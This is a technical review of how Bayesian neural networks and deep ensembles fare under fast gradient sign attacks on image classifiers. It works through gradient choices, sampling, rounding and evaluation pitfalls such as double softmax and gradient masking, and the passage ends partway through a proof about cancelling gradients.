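# Bayesian neural networks and ensembles under fast gradient sign attacks: what the comparisons show and what they cannot show

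## The attack, the two kinds of model and the usual test

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has changed so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the classifier gives it a wrong one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation than almost any other way of making such an image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as a by-product of a theory about why neural networks are so vulnerable to adversarial examples.

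Bayesian neural networks and ensembles average the predictions of many networks. Researchers developed them mainly to represent uncertainty, by spreading probability over several classes when the model has little evidence. Since 2017 researchers have also tested whether averaging makes these models harder to fool, usually by attacking them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and counting the images they still classify correctly. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from differences in how people ran this test.

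### One step uphill

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss L(x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y of an image x a small probability. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of that probability. An attacker leaves the weights alone and makes a small change to the image to raise the loss. Most of this literature uses a crude but convenient definition of small, which is that no pixel may change by more than a radius ε, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal attack as the change η that makes L(x + η, y) largest while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value.

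For a deep network the loss has many local peaks, and no formula gives the highest one. FGSM gets around this by pretending that the loss is a straight slope near x. On a straight slope the answer is immediate:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Attackers then clip the result to the valid pixel range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Clipping weakens the attack somewhat on images of black ink on white paper, since a pixel that is already black cannot get darker.

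A classifier with four inputs shows the whole calculation. It computes a score z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₃ − x₄ − 1.3 and turns it into a probability for class 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The "image" x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7) belongs to class 1. Its score is 1.8 − 0.8 + 2.0 − 0.7 − 1.3 = 1.0, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.73, so the classifier is right. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.73) times the weights, roughly (−0.81, 0.54, −1.08, 0.27), with signs (−, +, −, +). Multiplying these signs by ε = 0.2 and adding them to x gives the attacked input x′ = (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.9). The new score is 1.2 − 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.9 − 1.3 = −1.0. The probability of class 1 drops to 0.27, so the classifier picks the wrong class.

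The score fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 10 = 2, and no other change within the radius could have lowered it more. So FGSM is the best possible attack on a logistic classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

With four inputs, the attack needs a fairly large step, but real images have hundreds or thousands of inputs. If a linear score has n inputs and its weights have average absolute value m, FGSM shifts the score by ε · m · n, which grows with n even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. For an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 3.9, enough to lower a probability of 0.88 to 0.13. If the direction of each pixel's change is chosen at random instead, most of the changes cancel, the typical shift is about 0.14,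 and the probability stays close to 0.88. Random noise of the same size is therefore a poor substitute for an attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. At ε = 0.25, their attack caused a maxout network (a deep network made of piecewise linear units) to misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

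The linear explanation has held up less well than the attack itself. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes along a line through an image. It found that the output bends more along the FGSM direction than along random directions, while the linear explanation predicts that it should bend less. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear classifiers but only a rough guide for deep ones. FGSM uses only the slope of the loss at the starting point, which can point the wrong way if the loss bends a lot within the radius.

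Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size α, computing a fresh gradient each time and pulling the image back (the operation Π) whenever it strays further than ε from the original:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats FGSM as the one-step version of this more powerful attack.

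Both attacks need the gradient, so they assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model and can compute with it freely. For Bayesian networks, Feng and colleagues also let the attacker draw networks from the model's distribution over weights. This access is deliberately generous, because a model that withstands the best possible attack from someone with full knowledge of it also withstands attacks from people who know less.

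### Where the many networks come from

An ordinary network comes out of training with one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network comes out with a probability distribution over all the weights together. The modeller starts with a prior p(w), which describes plausible weights before any data, and Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood p(D | w), which measures how well the weights w fit the training data D. The result is the posterior, p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w). To classify an image, the model averages the predictions of all possible networks, each counting in proportion to its posterior probability:

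p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, wₛ)

In practice, people compute the right-hand side by drawing S sets of weights, running the image through each of the S networks, and taking the mean of the class probabilities. This mean is called the averaged prediction.

Sampling from the posterior is the hard part, because nobody can write down the posterior of a modern network in usable form. Every Bayesian neural network in practice therefore uses an approximate method, and these methods differ greatly in how much computation they need and in what they leave out.

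Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the reference method, but it takes a great deal of computation. It simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density and records its position, which is a set of network weights, at intervals. If the simulation runs long enough, the recorded weights are samples from the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. Even then, some researchers doubt that the particle visited the whole posterior. Feng and colleagues, who lacked such hardware, limited their own HMC tests to a network of about 100,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

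Variational inference gives up on the true posterior and fits a simpler distribution to it. In the version called Bayes by Backprop, from Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, each weight gets its own bell curve, with a mean and a spread that training adjusts. The training objective has two terms. One rewards fitting the data, and the other penalises the fitted distribution q for drifting away from the prior:

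minimise KL[ q(w) ‖ p(w) ] − E_q[ log p(D | w) ]

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The method only doubles the number of parameters, but independent bell curves cannot represent weights that vary together or a posterior with several separate peaks.

Monte Carlo dropout needs even less computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and engineers normally stop using it once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep it on, run the same image through the network several times with different units switched off each time, and average the outputs. They also prove that training with dropout amounts to a form of variational inference, which is why the method is classed as Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple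 and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, object that an approximation to the posterior should depend on the data, whereas the dropout rate is often fixed in advance. When it is, they find it more natural to call the result an ensemble of networks that share weights.

The Laplace approximation starts from a network already trained in the ordinary way. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), MacKay made the first extensive study of it in 1992. The method puts a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it stays flat. The covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. *Laplace Redux* (2021) describes computing that inverse as the only step beyond standard training. It is a large computation because the number of entries in the Hessian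 is the square of the number of weights, so practitioners often apply the method to the last layer alone.

A deep ensemble skips all of this. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks separately on the full training set, each from its own random starting weights and with the data in its own random order, and then average the predicted probabilities. Five networks is their recommended default. (The original recipe also has an optional extra, training on FGSM images with a very small radius, so it is worth checking whether a given "deep ensemble" includes it.)

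The ensemble's prediction is (1/K) Σₖ p(y | x, wₖ), which is the Bayesian formula with weights from a different source. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, treat the ensemble as an approximate posterior that puts all its probability on K isolated points. The main difference is that variational inference with bell curves and the Laplace approximation both draw members from the neighbourhood of one good solution, whereas an ensemble's members come from separate training runs, which tend to end at quite different solutions. The ensemble contains no information about the neighbourhood of any of these solutions.

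Bayesian networks and ensembles are less distinct than their names suggest. Izmailov and colleagues took HMC as their reference for the Bayesian answer and compared it with several methods that need less computation. Deep ensembles gave predictions closer to HMC's than standard variational inference did, although of the two only variational inference is called Bayesian. A variational network's performance under attack is therefore weak evidence for or against Bayesian inference itself.

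### Putting a number on uncertainty

The standard uncertainty score for both kinds of model is predictive entropy. If the averaged prediction gives class k a probability p̄ₖ, the entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ

It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. A single network has an entropy too, but with many members the score splits in two, as Feng and colleagues set out:

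entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information between the label and the weights

The first term on the right is data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which remains even if every member agrees that the image is ambiguous. The second is model (epistemic) uncertainty, which measures disagreement between members.

An example with two members and two classes shows the difference between data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Suppose both members give the probabilities (0.5, 0.5). The averaged prediction is also (0.5, 0.5), and its entropy is 0.69 with natural logarithms, all of it data uncertainty. Now suppose one member gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99). The averaged prediction and its entropy are the same as before, but each member's own entropy is only 0.06. The remaining 0.64 (calculated from unrounded values) is model uncertainty. An ordinary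 network has only one member and so lacks the model uncertainty term, which is the main advantage of the averaging models here.

### Accuracy against radius

The usual test is to attack each image in a test set at a given radius and report the share that the model still classifies correctly. Repeating this for a range of radii ε gives a curve that starts at ordinary test accuracy, where ε = 0, and generally falls as ε grows. Most papers in this area use the same few datasets and, at least for the headline number, the same radii.

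| Dataset | Images | Standard radius | In brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | items of clothing, greyscale | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, ten classes | 8/255 (about 0.03) | 8 |

The MNIST radius is much larger than the others, but MNIST images are almost pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that people can still read the digits after changes of about this size. An ordinary network misclassifies most of them. After normal training, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM at 0.3.

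Feng and colleagues say that researchers settled on these radii largely because standard models fail completely there. At the standard radius, a strong attack reduces nearly every undefended model's accuracy to almost zero, so a modest difference between two models would not show. Differences do appear at smaller radii, but Feng and colleagues found that accuracy there varies considerably with the random seed and training settings. A gap at one small radius from one training run is therefore weak evidence.

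The far end of the curve can also reveal a weak attack. Once ε passes 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, using FGSM alone. That accuracy cannot reflect real robustness, because the attack must have missed changes that would have lowered it.

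Accuracy under attack therefore needs to be distinguished from robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that a model classifies correctly after one named attack, such as FGSM. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change within the radius. Accuracy under attack can never be lower than robust accuracy, and it can be far higher, for instance when gradient masking leaves the attack with a zero or useless gradient. Many papers, including the one by Feng and colleagues, also use "robust accuracy" to mean accuracy under attack, so it helps to check which attack produced the number.

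### Why uncertainty looked promising

One reason to expect more from Bayesian networks and ensembles is that a single network can be overconfident. Gal and Ghahramani point out that it can give a class a probability close to 1 at points far from any training data, because it extends its fitted function in a straight line. Many functions fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions outside it. Averaging those predictions lowers the confidence where they differ.

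If attacked images lie in such places, slightly off the region that real images occupy, the members should disagree about them. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives a closely related version of the idea. Gradient attacks search for directions in which the loss changes quickly, and it is natural to link such rapid change to uncertainty in the prediction. On this view, disagreement could help in two ways. A perturbation that fools one member may not fool the others, so the average stays correct, and where the average is wrong, high entropy could at least flag the error.

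A model can be wrong but suitably unsure. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow radial basis function network, which can be confident only near the examples stored as its templates. FGSM at ε = 0.25 gave it a 55.4% error rate on MNIST, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. However, the network was a poor classifier even without the attack, and attempts to train deeper versions went poorly.

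The argument's weak point is its assumption that members disagree on attacked images, and the same paper gives a reason to doubt it. Goodfellow and colleagues made FGSM images against a deep maxout network and tested a much simpler linear classifier on them. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Those two models had little in common except their training data. The members of an ensemble, or of a Bayesian network, usually share their architecture as well, and an attacker in the white-box setting can attack all of them at once.

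## How the attack is computed on a model that averages many networks

FGSM needs one gradient for each image. An ordinary network has one, but a Bayesian neural network or an ensemble has one for every member, and the attacker must turn them into a single direction. Researchers have done this in three ways, which can give opposite steps on the same image. Only one of them uses the gradient of the loss for the model's actual prediction, which is the average over all members.

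### Three gradients

Let pₛ be the probability that member s assigns to the true class, and let Lₛ = −log pₛ be its loss. The averaged prediction for the true class over all S members is p̄ = (1/S) Σₛ pₛ.

The quickest method is to draw one member at random and follow its gradient, ∇Lₛ. This takes no more computation than attacking an ordinary network, but it ignores the other members that contribute to the prediction.

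Another method is to take the mean of the members' gradients:

(1/S) Σₛ ∇Lₛ

Carbone and colleagues define FGSM for Bayesian networks using the mean of the members' loss gradients, which is the exact gradient of the members' average loss. Their theorem about cancelling gradients concerns this mean.

Feng and colleagues recommend averaging the probabilities first and taking the loss afterwards, which gives ∇(−log p̄). The model outputs p̄, so this gradient measures how fast the model's own loss rises. It also has a simple relation to the members' gradients. By the chain rule,

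∇(−log p̄) = −(1/p̄) ∇p̄ = −(1/(S p̄)) Σₛ ∇pₛ

Since Lₛ = −log pₛ, each member has ∇pₛ = −pₛ ∇Lₛ. Substituting this gives

∇(−log p̄) = Σₛ aₛ ∇Lₛ, with aₛ = pₛ / (p₁ + … + p_S)

The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is a weighted mean of the gradients of the members' losses, and each member's weight is proportional to the probability it gives the true class. Members that already give the true class a low probability have little effect on the gradient, because lowering that probability further barely changes the average. For example, halving a member's probability raises its own loss by 0.69, whether the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45 or from 0.01 to 0.005. But in a model with two members, the first change lowers the average probability by 0.225 and the second by only 0.0025.

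Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, derive the same gradient as a ratio of two posterior averages, for a more general attack in which the attacker chooses a target distribution over the labels. They warn that estimating both averages from a finite sample makes the ratio biased, and they construct an unbiased estimator. This problem mostly does not affect FGSM, because the denominator is one positive number shared by all the pixels. An error in it cannot change any sign, although noise in the numerator can.

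### An example where the gradients disagree

Suppose a model averages two logistic members that share a single input. Member 1 has weight +2 on the input and gives the true class a probability of 0.9. Member 2 has weight −1 and gives the true class a probability of 0.1. The averaged probability is 0.5, which is on the decision boundary, so any decrease makes the model misclassify the input.

A logistic member's gradient is −(1 − pₛ) times its weight. For member 1 that is −0.1 × 2 = −0.2, and for member 2 it is −0.9 × (−1) = +0.9. The mean of the gradients is +0.35, so FGSM raises the input. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.9 = −0.09, so FGSM lowers it. With a step of 0.1, the true class gets these probabilities:

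| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| raised by 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.091 | 0.504 |
| lowered by 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.109 | 0.495 |

Only lowering the input fools the model. Raising it increases the members' average loss from 1.204 to 1.240, which is the quantity that following the mean of gradients is meant to increase. But nearly all of that increase comes from member 2, which was already wrong, and the loss of the averaged prediction falls from 0.693 to 0.685. An attacker who follows the gradient of one randomly drawn member takes the right step only if the draw is member 1.

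The mean of gradients is probably popular partly because of a rule that is correct in its own setting. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend Expectation over Transformation for classifiers with random parts. This technique uses the fact that the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients. They average the classifier's output, so the rule gives ∇p̄ and therefore the right signs. Applied to the members' losses, the same rule gives the gradient of the average loss, not the gradient of the loss of the average prediction. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, note that these two gradients are equal when the loss is linear in the prediction, but generally not for the usual logarithmic loss.

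*CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on attacking several image classifiers at once, uses the average loss because it is easier to optimise. It notes that, by Jensen's inequality, the loss of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average loss. This is a good argument for the paper's own attack, which is targeted. The attacker picks a wrong class and lowers the average loss for that class, which also lowers the upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. FGSM usually raises the loss for the true class instead, and the example shows that raising the average loss does not guarantee a rise in the loss of the averaged prediction.

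The attacker can also average the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) recommends this over averaging probabilities or losses. In the example, averaging logits gives the right step, because the mean logit has slope +0.5 and FGSM therefore lowers the input. But the gradient used is that of a model that averages logits, and the models here average probabilities.

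Feng and colleagues call the mean of gradients the weaker attack for convex losses. The difference in strength depends on how much the members disagree. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, their gradients get weights of 0.52 and 0.48, so the weighted mean is almost the same as the plain mean. This is typical of clean images that every member classifies correctly with confidence. The two means differ more on images that are hard to classify, and in the later steps of PGD, when some members are already wrong and others are not. Averaging the gradients therefore probably weakens PGD more than it weakens FGSM.

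### Too few samples

An attacker can use every member of a deep ensemble to compute the gradient sign step. A Bayesian network usually draws new members for each prediction, so the attacker computes the step on one draw and the model classifies the perturbed input with another.

Däubener and Fischer describe the consequence geometrically. Suppose the scores are linear in the input, and let α be the angle between the attack and the direction that would lower the true class's lead fastest for the members drawn at prediction time. The attack fails if its length is less than

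lead of the true class / (size of the lead's gradient × cos α)

The larger the angle, the more the attacker must change the input. The angle grows when the members' gradients vary a lot and their mean is small, and it shrinks when the attacker draws more members. It does not reach zero even with unlimited draws, because the prediction is still random.

Suppose the members' gradients for a single pixel follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is five times its mean. One member's gradient then has the correct sign 58% of the time, the average of ten members' gradients 74%, and the average of a hundred 98%. If all pixels count equally in a linear score, the attack achieves about 16% of its full effect with one member, 47% with ten and 95% with a hundred.

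In Däubener and Fischer's experiments, every model's accuracy under attack fell as the number of members used to compute the attack rose from 1 to 100, and in some cases to 1,000. The number used for prediction had little effect. A variational network on Fashion-MNIST had 35.8% accuracy under attack when it predicted with one member and 36.5% when it averaged 100. These attacks limited the total length of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, but the sampling problem is the same.

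*Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) compares two versions of PGD on a Bayesian network trained on attacked images. When PGD used the gradient of one random member at each step, the network kept 37.6% accuracy at a radius of 0.035 and 21.1% at 0.07. When PGD averaged gradients over several members, accuracy fell to 30.3% and 8.6%. Averaging gradients can therefore make the attack much stronger than using a single member, even though the mean is not the gradient of the model's own loss. One-member PGD draws a new member at each step, so its errors partly average out over many steps. One-member FGSM takes only one step, so its error is not averaged out.

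There is no agreed number of samples. Carbone and colleagues used 250 for each image, while Feng and colleagues used ten for each step and found no need for more. The right number depends on how much the members' gradients vary, so it makes sense to add samples until accuracy under attack stops falling.

### Large logits

When a network is very confident, rounding can leave the attacker with no gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the true class's logit is p − 1, where p is that class's probability. For every other class, it is that class's probability. If p is close enough to 1, the computer stores it as exactly 1, and p − 1 becomes 0.

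*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) calculates how confident a model must be before the true class's gradient rounds to zero. It measures confidence by the logit margin, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives the true class. The gradient rounds to zero above a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic, and 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16, where 5.5 corresponds to a probability of 99.6%. The gradients of the other classes stay nonzero up to a margin of about 88, because they are small numbers that the computer never adds to 1.

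Barron and colleagues study this fault in training, but it also affects attacks, in two stages. Between 16.6 and 88, FGSM still takes a full-sized step because it uses only the sign of each gradient. That step raises the logits of the wrong classes and ignores the logit of the true class, so it may point in a poor direction. Above 88, every gradient is zero and so is its sign, so FGSM returns the image unchanged, which counts as an attack that the model withstood.

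Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify such rounding errors as a key reason attacks with the usual loss overestimate robustness. They rescale the logits before computing the loss, using the gap between the two largest. This is harmless for a single network, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Feng and colleagues divide the logits of a Bayesian network by 100. With two classes, a margin of 20 becomes 0.2 and the probability becomes 0.55, which leaves a gradient large enough for the attack to use.

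Rescaling changes the prediction of a model that averages probabilities, because it makes very confident members count about as much as less confident ones. The attacker is then working on a slightly different model and has to run the resulting images through the original one, as Feng and colleagues do.

### A second softmax

Standard attack software expects logits and applies the softmax itself. A Bayesian network outputs probabilities, because it averages after the softmax. If a researcher passes these probabilities to the software unchanged, the software applies a second softmax. Feng and colleagues found this mistake in the code of every earlier evaluation they examined. They explain that the second softmax makes the probabilities more uniform, which weakens the attack.

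With two classes, however, it cannot weaken FGSM, rounding aside. The second softmax turns p̄ into

e^p̄ / (e^p̄ + e^(1−p̄)) = σ(2p̄ − 1)

where σ is the logistic function. The gradient of the new loss, −log σ(2p̄ − 1), is

−2 (1 − σ(2p̄ − 1)) ∇p̄

and the correct gradient is −(1/p̄) ∇p̄. Both are ∇p̄ multiplied by a negative number, so they have the same sign at every pixel, and FGSM produces exactly the same image. The same goes for each step of PGD, which also uses only signs.

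With three or more classes, the signs can differ. The second softmax makes the gradient −∇p̄ plus a weighted sum of the gradients of all the class probabilities. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to the true class, 0.4 to a rival and 0.1 to a third class, and brightening a pixel changes these at rates of 0.01, 0.20 and −0.21. The correct gradient is −0.02, so FGSM darkens the pixel. With a second softmax, the gradient is about +0.01, so FGSM brightens it. Brightening raises the true class's probability, which FGSM is meant to lower, but it raises the rival's by much more and might even help to cause an error.

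The second softmax does clearer harm to the size of the gradient. When the class in the loss has a probability p̄ near zero, ∇p̄ is tiny, but the correct factor 1/p̄ is large enough to compensate. With two classes, the second softmax replaces 1/p̄ with a factor that never exceeds 1.5, so the gradient stays tiny and may round to zero. This can ruin a targeted attack, because the probability of its chosen class usually starts near zero. It also weakens any attack whose step length depends on the size of the gradient.

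The faults can also interact. In the example with two logistic members, applying a second softmax to each member shrinks the mean of gradients from +0.35 to nearly zero, about +0.006. Both values have the wrong sign, so removing the extra softmax while still averaging the gradients would not have improved that attack.

### Normalisation layers in training mode

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal feature and divide by a measure of spread. During training these layers calculate both numbers from the current batch of images. At test time they should use fixed values stored from training.

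If batch normalization layers stay in training mode, the prediction for one image depends on the other images in its batch. For example, if an attack adds 2 to the same feature in every image of a batch, the batch mean also rises by 2, and the layer cancels the change when it subtracts the mean. If the researcher later tests the attacked images in a different batch, the network computes a slightly different function from the one the attacker used. Feng and colleagues warn that, in tests of uncertainty, the batch statistics themselves may help to distinguish clean images from attacked ones when the two are processed in separate batches.

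Monte Carlo dropout needs dropout to stay on at prediction time. In common software, one switch puts both dropout and normalisation into training mode, so it is easy to turn on training mode for normalisation by mistake. Feng and colleagues recommend holding the normalisation layers fixed while keeping every random part of the network active.

### Gradient masking and its signs

Gradient masking occurs when an attack fails because the gradient is zero or uninformative, even though harmful changes exist within the radius. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as a local gradient that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial example. A zero gradient alone does not prove masking, because the loss might be flat throughout the radius. Telling the two cases apart requires searching for harmful changes by other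 means.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one major machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They also list warning signs of masking.

One sign that an attack is failing is that PGD does no better than FGSM. PGD is the more powerful attack, so it should find at least as many errors, and if it finds fewer, it has probably got stuck. Readers can't check this when a paper reports only FGSM.

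Accuracy that stays flat as the radius grows is another warning sign, because even the most robust classifier must fail once the radius is large enough. Gradients that round to zero make accuracy completely flat, because the perturbation is then zero at every radius. But a short flat stretch at very small radii is normal.

Athalye and colleagues would also suspect masking if random search finds errors that the gradient attack missed, or if an attacker without access to the gradient does better than one with it. As more direct checks, Feng and colleagues advise monitoring the size of the gradients during the attack and, if the full model seems robust, attacking a single network with fixed weights from the posterior.

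A model can pass all these tests and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network. It showed none of the five signs on the checklist from Athalye and colleagues, yet most of its apparent robustness came from masking. The paper recommends adding attacks that average over the randomness to the checklist. That recommendation applies directly to Bayesian networks, whose predictions are random in much the same way.

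### Attacking the network at the posterior mean

An image that fools the model counts against it however the attacker found it, so the attacker can use a gradient other than the model's own. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) do this in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* with a method they call MEAN. They set every weight of a variational network to the mean of its Gaussian distribution, which produces one ordinary network. They then compute FGSM on that network and test the resulting image on the full Bayesian model.

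The tests of MEAN used small variational networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 1,000 attacked images, radii from 0.05 to 0.25 and predictions averaged over 50 members. The networks were often so confident that the usual loss had no gradient, so the attacks used a loss computed from the logits. MEAN matched FGSM computed with up to five sampled members on MNIST and up to seven on Fashion-MNIST. It took 88 milliseconds per batch on MNIST, compared with 366 for five-member FGSM, and 107 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 700 for seven-member FGSM.

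Däubener and colleagues also compared the gradient signs directly, using a gradient from 100 sampled members as the reference. The signs from MEAN matched the reference on about 70% of the pixels, more than the signs from one, five or ten members did. Guessing would match about 50%. By the same rough arithmetic as before, 70% agreement produces only 40% of the full effect on a linear score, though agreement may well be higher on the pixels that matter most.

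MEAN saves time but is not the strongest available attack. PGD on the full model, with several members drawn at each step, usually beat it. Running PGD on the mean network instead did not help, because the images became so specialised to that one network that they worked less well on the Bayesian model. Däubener and colleagues also used MEAN to produce attacked images for training. This took 134 seconds on MNIST, compared with 592 for PGD with five members, but training with PGD gave more robust networks.

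Computing the gradient at the average weights suits a posterior approximated by one bell curve per weight, but not a deep ensemble, because there is no reason to expect that averaging the weights of separately trained members would produce a working classifier. With only five or so members, though, an attacker can easily compute the exact gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction.

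## What theory says about gradients that cancel

A Bayesian neural network might defeat FGSM even when the attacker makes no mistakes. If the gradients of its sampled networks point in opposite directions, they cancel when averaged, leaving the attacker no gradient to follow. Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that this cancellation is exact under ideal conditions.

### Partners with opposite slopes

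Real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. This part is called the data manifold, or the data surface in this report. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in every image, so brightening one moves an image off the surface.

Carbone and colleagues assume unlimited training data and a network wide enough to fit any function. Under these assumptions, earlier convergence results imply that training brings the loss to zero everywhere on the surface the data lie on. The loss therefore doesn't change along that surface, and any remaining gradient must point off it. If the data filled the whole space around an image, no direction would lead off the surface, and a gradient attack on that image would fail.

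Training does not constrain the network's output off the surface. Suppose the output rises with slope 3 as an image leaves the surface. Adding a function that is zero on the surface but falls with slope 6 in that direction changes the slope to −3 without changing the fit to the data, and a wide enough network can represent the sum. Under a flat prior, which favours no weights over any others, two networks that fit equally well have the same posterior density. Carbone and colleagues conclude that the slopes cancel in pairs, so the posterior average of the loss gradient is zero at almost every point on the surface.

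This last step, from partners to a vanishing average, requires the networks with a given slope to have the same total probability as those with the opposite slope. If a posterior has four equally probable networks, three with slope +1 and one with slope −1, each has a partner with the opposite slope, but the average slope is +0.5. The 2020 paper presents the cancellation as a theorem. A later paper by the same six researchers, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025; online April 2024), describes it as a conjecture that rested on the existence of partners.

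The assumption of zero loss is also a problem, because zero loss would protect a single ordinary network too. A loss can't be negative, so wherever a smooth loss equals zero it is at its minimum, and its slope is zero in every direction. Rounding aside, real classifiers don't reach zero loss, because the softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1. It makes more sense to study the slope of the network's output, as the later proof does.

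### The proof with Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. Its kernel, K(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A Bayesian network with independent Gaussian priors on its weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. This helps because the posterior mean of a Gaussian process has a simple form:

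m(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ, and the coefficients αᵢ depend on the training data but not on x.

Bortolussi and colleagues assume that the data lie on a linear subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. Let v be a direction at right angles to it, so that v · xᵢ = 0 for every training input. If the kernel depends only on the dot product, K(x, x′) = g(x · x′), the slope of the mean in direction v is

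Σᵢ αᵢ g′(x · xᵢ) (v · xᵢ) = 0

The kernel of a wide, fully connected network also depends on the lengths of x and x′. This adds a term proportional to v · x, which is zero when x lies on the subspace. The proof then uses the known result that the wide network's posterior converges to that of the Gaussian process. The proof also covers classification, where the mean is that of the score before the model turns it into a probability.

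Unlike the 2020 argument, this proof works for any number of training points and doesn't need zero loss. With limited data, a slope along the subspace can remain.

The gradients cancel because data on the subspace contain no information about slopes off it, so these slopes keep their prior distribution, which is symmetric around zero. For these kernels, the slopes are also independent of the function's values on the subspace. The averaged probability and the members' average loss therefore both have zero slope off the subspace. The choice between their gradients matters a lot in practice but makes no difference here.

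The theorem also requires the subspace to pass through the origin, which is easy to overlook. If one pixel always has the value 1 in training, a linear model's predictions on the training data depend only on the sum of that pixel's weight and the constant term. If the data fix this sum at 3 and the two have the same prior, each has a posterior mean of 1.5, so dimming the pixel changes the mean prediction. A black background stored as 0 satisfies the theorem's assumption, but some software rescales it to −1, which violates the assumption.

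### Data on a line

Bortolussi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two inputs, data on the line x₁ = x₂ and the target function 0.2x₁² − x₁. A training point has the form (t, t). Moving off the line from (1, 1) leads to (1 + h, 1 − h), and the dot product with the training point is

(1 + h)t + (1 − h)t = 2t

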